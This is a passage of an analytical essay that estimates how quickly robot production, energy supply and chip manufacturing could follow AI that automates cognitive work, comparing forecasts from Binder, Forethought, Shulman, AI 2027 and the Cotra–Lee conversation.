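Energy limits growth too, because it takes energy to build the equipment that supplies energy. Solar panels take about a year to produce as much energy as went into making them, so an economy that ran only on solar power could not grow by more than about 100% a year without using energy more efficiently. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's article similarly suggested that they had greatly underestimated how long a solar-powered factory would take to copy itself. The forum post on automation and growth draws the opposite conclusion, because a limit of 100% a year is far above the 30% that defines explosive growth.

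A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the limit lower for an economy that uses today's technology. Solar electricity generation would take 1.6 years to replace all its direct and indirect inputs, which caps growth at 0.64 per year. The whole economy would grow at 0.48 per year, compared with 1.15 if it kept using fossil fuels. These rates exclude offices and other things that only human workers need, and they assume emergency use.

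Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades outdoors. Binder therefore sketched a system with very thin panels, designed to last only one year. Counting storage and 1,000 km power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After also accounting for supply chain delays and the energy needed to build its factories, Binder estimates the system could double in about 16 days. The design relies on plentiful robot labour and a kind of solar cell that companies do not yet make at scale.

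That does not mean the whole economy could double in 16 days. Even if energy were free, the growth rate in the model with today's technology would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel mills and machine tools would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with much faster growth, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. He made no similar estimate of how quickly robots could copy themselves with better technology, because robot production is harder to work out from basic physics.

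## How long after cognitive automation could physical automation follow?

If AI could already do nearly all computer work, it would probably take about ten more years to build enough robots for world output to grow 30% a year. The fastest plausible expansion might take five years, and a slow one more than 25. The range is wide because nobody knows how long it will take to develop robots that can do most manual jobs, or how quickly their number would double after that. AI systems could keep improving in the meantime, since improving software doesn't require robots.

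### Five stages, partly at the same time

| Stage | Time at today's pace | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control good enough for most manual jobs | 5–10 years | Designing models, running simulations | Recording real work, finding rare failures |
| A design that lasts and suits mass production | 1–3 years | Engineering | Wear tests |
| Factories and parts | 6–9 months in China, 2 years or more in most Western countries | Planning, finding suppliers | Construction, making machine tools |
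| Installation | Up to 2–3 years | Programming, training staff | Fitting equipment, safety checks |
| Growth to 20 million robots | About 4 years, including the factories | Running the expansion | Waiting for equipment and parts |

The time for control is Roland Berger's estimate for open-ended tasks, and the factory times come from Denain and Rivière. The other figures are rough estimates. The stages could take well over ten years if they happened one after another, but several can overlap.

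Control is mostly a software problem, so AI that could do research as well as people should shorten this stage more than the others. A company could also shorten it by using more robots. By the earlier calculation, one robot would need about 5,000 hours of faultless work to show that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts. A thousand robots could do that in five hours, although they would need to work in varied workplaces for the result to mean much.

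Wear tests are harder to speed up. A robot meant to last 20,000 hours takes 2.3 years to reach that age, even if it runs nonstop. Engineers can run parts under heavier loads to wear them out sooner, but such tests can miss faults that appear only in ordinary use.

Companies can build robot factories before the problem of controlling robots is solved, as Tesla is doing in Fremont, though a better design could make the production line obsolete. Governments can also write safety standards early. But the number of robots can't grow quickly until the factories are running, so AI can do least to speed up this last stage.

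### How many robots would be enough?

If factories had built 20 million robots that worked around the clock at human speed, each robot would do the work of about 4.4 people, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time worker works about 2,000. Together they would do the work of about 88 million people, or 2% to 3% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. At 40% of human speed, they would do the work of about 35 million.

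If each hour of this work were worth $30, the 20 million robots would add about $5.3 trillion a year, or 5% of world output. Over the four years it took to build them, that would raise annual growth by a little over one percentage point.

If two billion people do mainly physical work, cognitive work is plentiful, and output rises in step with physical work, then raising output by 30% in a year would take the equivalent of 600 million extra workers, or about 137 million robots. Manufacturers will make about 54,000 humanoids in 2026.

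The next year's growth would have to be 30% of a larger total, which includes the robots already at work. If the robots do the work of F people and their number grows by a fraction *g* each year, total physical work grows 30% a year once

F = 0.3 × 2 billion / (*g* − 0.3)

The table shows how long it would take to get from 20 million robots to that point.

| Number of robots doubles every | Years until 30% growth | Robots at work by then |
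|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 | 51 million |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 196 million |
| 2 years | 11.8 | 1.2 billion |
| 3 years | Never | – |

Robots whose number doubles every three years never get there, because they increase by only 26% a year.

These figures ignore wear, which matters a great deal for machines that run nonstop. A robot with a working life of 20,000 hours would last 2.3 years at this pace, so makers would have to replace almost nine million of the 20 million robots every year. If robots lasted only 5,000 hours, makers would have to replace 35 million a year, more than the industry would be producing at that stage in most scenarios.

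A smaller number of robots could still start the process if they worked mainly on capital goods, the machines and buildings that produce other things. Machinery and metals make up about 1.7% of US output. If these industries employ the same share of the world's workers, they have about 60 million, and 20 million robots could more than double their labour. The robots could begin with the night and weekend shifts.

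World output would show little of this at first. It would happen only if enough robots went to factories and building sites, since robots that stack supermarket shelves don't help make more robots. Forethought expects early autonomous robots to specialise in making other robots because that work would be so valuable.

The next table combines the stages into three illustrative cases. Each starts when AI can do nearly all computer work, and assumes that manufacturers are making 200,000 humanoids a year when robots become able to do most manual jobs. Denain and Rivière expect production to reach that rate by the end of 2027.

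| | Very fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until robots can do most manual jobs | 1 year | 3 years | 8 years |
| Yearly growth in output after that | 5.6-fold | 3.3-fold | 2-fold |
| Time to the first 20 million robots | 3 years | 4 years | 6.1 years |
| Doubling time after that | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Time to 30% growth | 0.7 years | 3.3 years | 11.8 years |
| **Total** | **4.7 years** | **10.3 years** | **25.9 years** |

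The middle case assumes output grows fast enough for makers to reach the centre of Denain and Rivière's "plausible" range after three years. The very fast case requires output to grow faster than it did for any wartime product in their comparison.

### Shulman and *AI 2027*: a year or two

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised on the *Takeoff speeds report*, described one of the fastest scenarios for this transition on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. In his scenario, AI systems that already far surpass people at cognitive work first take over machines that software can control, such as cars and existing robots. Manual labor is then the scarcest input, so people provide it, following instructions that AI gives them through a phone and a headset.

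Shulman estimates that hand motions are only about 10% of the work people do in a rich country, because even factory workers spend much of their time looking and deciding. Moving people out of offices could therefore expand manual work about tenfold. These workers would convert the car industry to making robots, and Shulman, like Todd, thinks it could make a billion a year. Shulman expects robots to match the physical work of all people in less than a year, and then to double in number within months.

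Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, most of that cost falls on the first year's output, which raises the factory cost per robot about tenfold. This could make the factories too expensive to build, but Shulman argues that free cognitive labour, better designs and mass production would cut other costs by a similar factor. A robot that did several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year would still pay for itself within months.

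That shows whether the expansion would be profitable, but not how quickly car plants could make robots. Matching two billion physical workers would take about 460 million robots, or about six months of production at a billion a year. But based on Denain and Rivière's estimate of factory space, converting every car plant would yield only about 80 million a year, so production would take almost six years. The gain from moving people out of offices would also be much smaller worldwide than in rich countries.

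In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems become far better than people at every cognitive task by December 2027. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI directs human workers in building factories. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones would double their output in about a year on their own, and trade with the ordinary economy speeds up their growth.

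One reason given for that doubling time is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison leaves out the suppliers, as does Forethought's estimate from US factories.

The scenario needs a million robots a month that can help to build factories, so the roughly four million robot vacuum cleaners and drones that manufacturers already make each month don't count. Makers shipped about 5,300 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026. If output keeps doubling every seven to nine months, it will reach 50,000 to 90,000 a month by the end of 2028, at most a tenth of the scenario's figure. The scenario assumes that superintelligent AI will close the gap, so it can't yet be refuted, but production is not on course to reach a million a month without that help.

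AI itself is much closer to the scenario's schedule. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress is running at about 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. The group's earlier *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put it at about 65%. Both estimates rely on measures such as how much AI speeds up coding, not on robot output. If the whole timeline stretched in proportion, robot production would reach a million a month between spring 2029 and mid-2030.

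Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that the scenario shows roughly the most likely course of events, while its authors' median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035. The end of 2028 was therefore not a central forecast either.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes even faster growth. Rodriguez and Cox report that it shows output growing about 85% a year by 2032–33. If physical work had to keep up with output, the number of robots would have to double at least every 13 or 14 months. Humanoid robot production has been growing faster than that, but the scenario would need this growth at a scale thousands of times larger.

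### Forethought: industry follows software

Forethought's researchers expect an industrial explosion too, but they think it will start later than the rapid improvement of AI and move more slowly at first. They expect physical tasks to be automated later because AI research involves a narrower range of tasks and takes place entirely on computers, and because training data for physical work are scarcer.

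Forethought expects physical automation to proceed more slowly than cognitive automation because robots improve more slowly than AI. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, so the amount of AI work a dollar buys doubles about every eight months. Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. Even with a perfect humanoid design, building the first million robots would also take years, while companies can copy a new AI model immediately.

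Human workers directed by AI would fill part of the gap between cognitive and physical automation, as in Shulman's account. Once they can't work any more efficiently, demand for robots would drive the next stage.

The study is less clear about how quickly the number of robots would double, estimating about a year in its main text and "a few years" in its appendix. The last doubling took about six years, and the appendix also points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. The difference matters because, in the table above, growth reaches 30% in 3.3 years with a one-year doubling time but never does with a three-year doubling time.

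The table assumes a constant doubling time, but Forethought expects it to shorten as robots become cheaper to make. If the number of robots first doubled every two years, and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, as costs do across the economy, the economy would reach 30% growth in about 6.3 years instead of 11.8. Moderate learning could therefore make up for much of a slow start, if the learning rates discussed earlier also apply to complete factories.

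In the last stage Forethought describes, tiny machines build things far faster than robots could. Fruit flies, which have brains and bodies, can double their numbers in days. If AI found a way to make such machines early, most of the calculations about gears and factories would no longer apply. But nobody knows how to build them, so they are a weak basis for estimating the next ten years.

### Asterisk: 10 to 20 years after a working prototype

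In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand everything they depend on, including mines, power plants and chip factories, if all people disappeared. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

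Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired robots, and doesn't think such a prototype exists yet. One of Lee's examples of slow deployment is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. The robots already seemed to work well six years before the conversation, but they are still far from common, even though the company has grown. Lee also mentions the driverless taxi company Waymo, whose cars now work but will take years to replace most taxis. Both cases suggest that a machine can be good enough to use long before it is profitable, approved and easy to maintain.

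Cotra asks whether to extrapolate production once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough. If production started at 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled every year, the total ever made would pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040. If production kept doubling every seven months, as it does now, the total would pass 100 million around the end of 2032. Lee's 10 to 20 years is therefore close to what yearly doubling implies, provided those years are counted from when the robots are good enough.

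Lee accepts that learning curves make manufacturing costs fairly predictable, but doesn't think repairs are. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be uneconomic no matter how cheap it was to make. This is a strong point because a robot that works around the clock wears out several times faster than one that works a single shift.

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are held back more by their control systems than by their bodies. If so, better software could make the existing robots useful, and the 10 to 20 years might already have started. Lee doubts this because human hands have so many touch sensors and such fine control. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if companies redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

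Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. Such a system would fail Cotra's test because it could never run without people, but it might still grow quickly. By the same arithmetic as Binder's, people doing 1% of the work could support up to 100 times as much output. Lee replies that the remaining work is spread out, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. This would reduce the multiple. Still, explosive growth could come long before AI could operate without people, so Lee's 50-year median is a poor guide to when growth might speed up.

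In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect delay. They argue that new methods spread through the economy only as fast as people, companies and institutions change, which usually takes decades. This applies more to buyers who have to reorganise around robots than to a robot maker that uses its own products to expand, because the maker needs to change only itself and its suppliers.

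Economists also tend to doubt that capable robots will arrive soon. In a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Under that scenario, robots can do tasks in any home faster and more reliably than people and can do every task in an autonomous factory. But the scenario also requires AI to outperform all software engineers and match highly competent chief executives, so the economists might have given a higher chance to the robot capabilities alone.

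### AI could improve without robots

A slow rollout of robots would delay explosive growth in output, but would not by itself prevent AI from improving very quickly. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The gains below are their estimates of how far each loop could increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) before reaching physical limits.

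| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training data | About 3 months to train a new model | 10 trillion-fold (10^13) |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to put designs into production | 1 million-fold (10^6) |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | 100,000-fold (10^5) |

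Only the chip production loop needs robots. The software loop alone would bring gains equal to about four jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. These figures are extrapolated far beyond anything researchers have observed, so the order of the loops is more reliable than the sizes of the gains.

Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would make AI progress accelerate. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90% if robots build chip factories too. Robots therefore matter for AI progress mainly if software improvements alone can't sustain that acceleration.

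*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a similar split. People who expect a fast takeoff think better algorithms will cause three to twelve months of very rapid AI progress, and that industry will speed up afterwards. People who expect a slower takeoff think chips and robots will drive the process over 5 to 20 years. In their view, the speed of construction limits AI capability as well as output.

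The number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year, according to 80,000 Hours. It calculates that if AI compressed three years of this progress into one, ten million AI workers would become about 270 million on the same chips. Those workers could transform software, mathematics and hacking while factories looked much as they do today.

Eventually, the shortage of physical labour would hold back AI companies too. 80,000 Hours expects that an additional AI chip would then earn less than it cost to make, and that robots would become the most profitable thing to build. This would limit funding for AI as well as output growth, although by then AI might be far more capable than people.

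The software loop also takes time, because developers must train a new model before an improvement takes effect. AI Futures Project recently added this training time to its forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. Even so, a delay of months is far shorter than the years it could take to supply the robots.

### Chips and data centres

AI progress also depends on the physical work of building chips and data centres. People and existing machines do this work quickly today. 80,000 Hours estimates that the total computing power of AI chips roughly doubles every year. Companies could keep expanding computing capacity for some time without humanoid robots, but they would compete with robot makers for electricians, machine tools and power equipment.

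If software improvements triple the number of AI workers each chip can run every year, and the stock of chips doubles every year, ten million AI workers would become about 2.2 billion after three years. If chip production stopped but existing chips kept working and software improved at the same rate, the number would still reach 270 million, one-eighth as many. The gap would probably be larger in practice, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so software progress would slow too.

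Building more chip factories takes years, but companies can expand their computing power sooner. Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of AI chips takes about 12 months. A company could get more for one large training run even faster by diverting chips from other uses. AI could also design better chips for existing factories, although putting a new design into large-scale production takes months.

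Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, restarting the factories might take decades, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies would have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI could work out much of it by experiment. Cotra also guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, which roughly indicates how much work robots would have to take over before chip production could grow without people.

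Electricity could become a limit before that. AI data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity, according to 80,000 Hours. If their use doubled every year, it would reach 32% of today's supply after five years and all of it within seven. More efficient chips would delay this, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build and need many of the same workers as factories.

Robots would need chips too. At Binder's figure of $425,000 of computing equipment for every 130 workers replaced, 20 million robots working around the clock would need about $290 billion of equipment, roughly half of what the robots themselves would cost at $30,000 each. If chip factories could not expand in time, robot makers and AI companies would have to bid against each other for the same chips.
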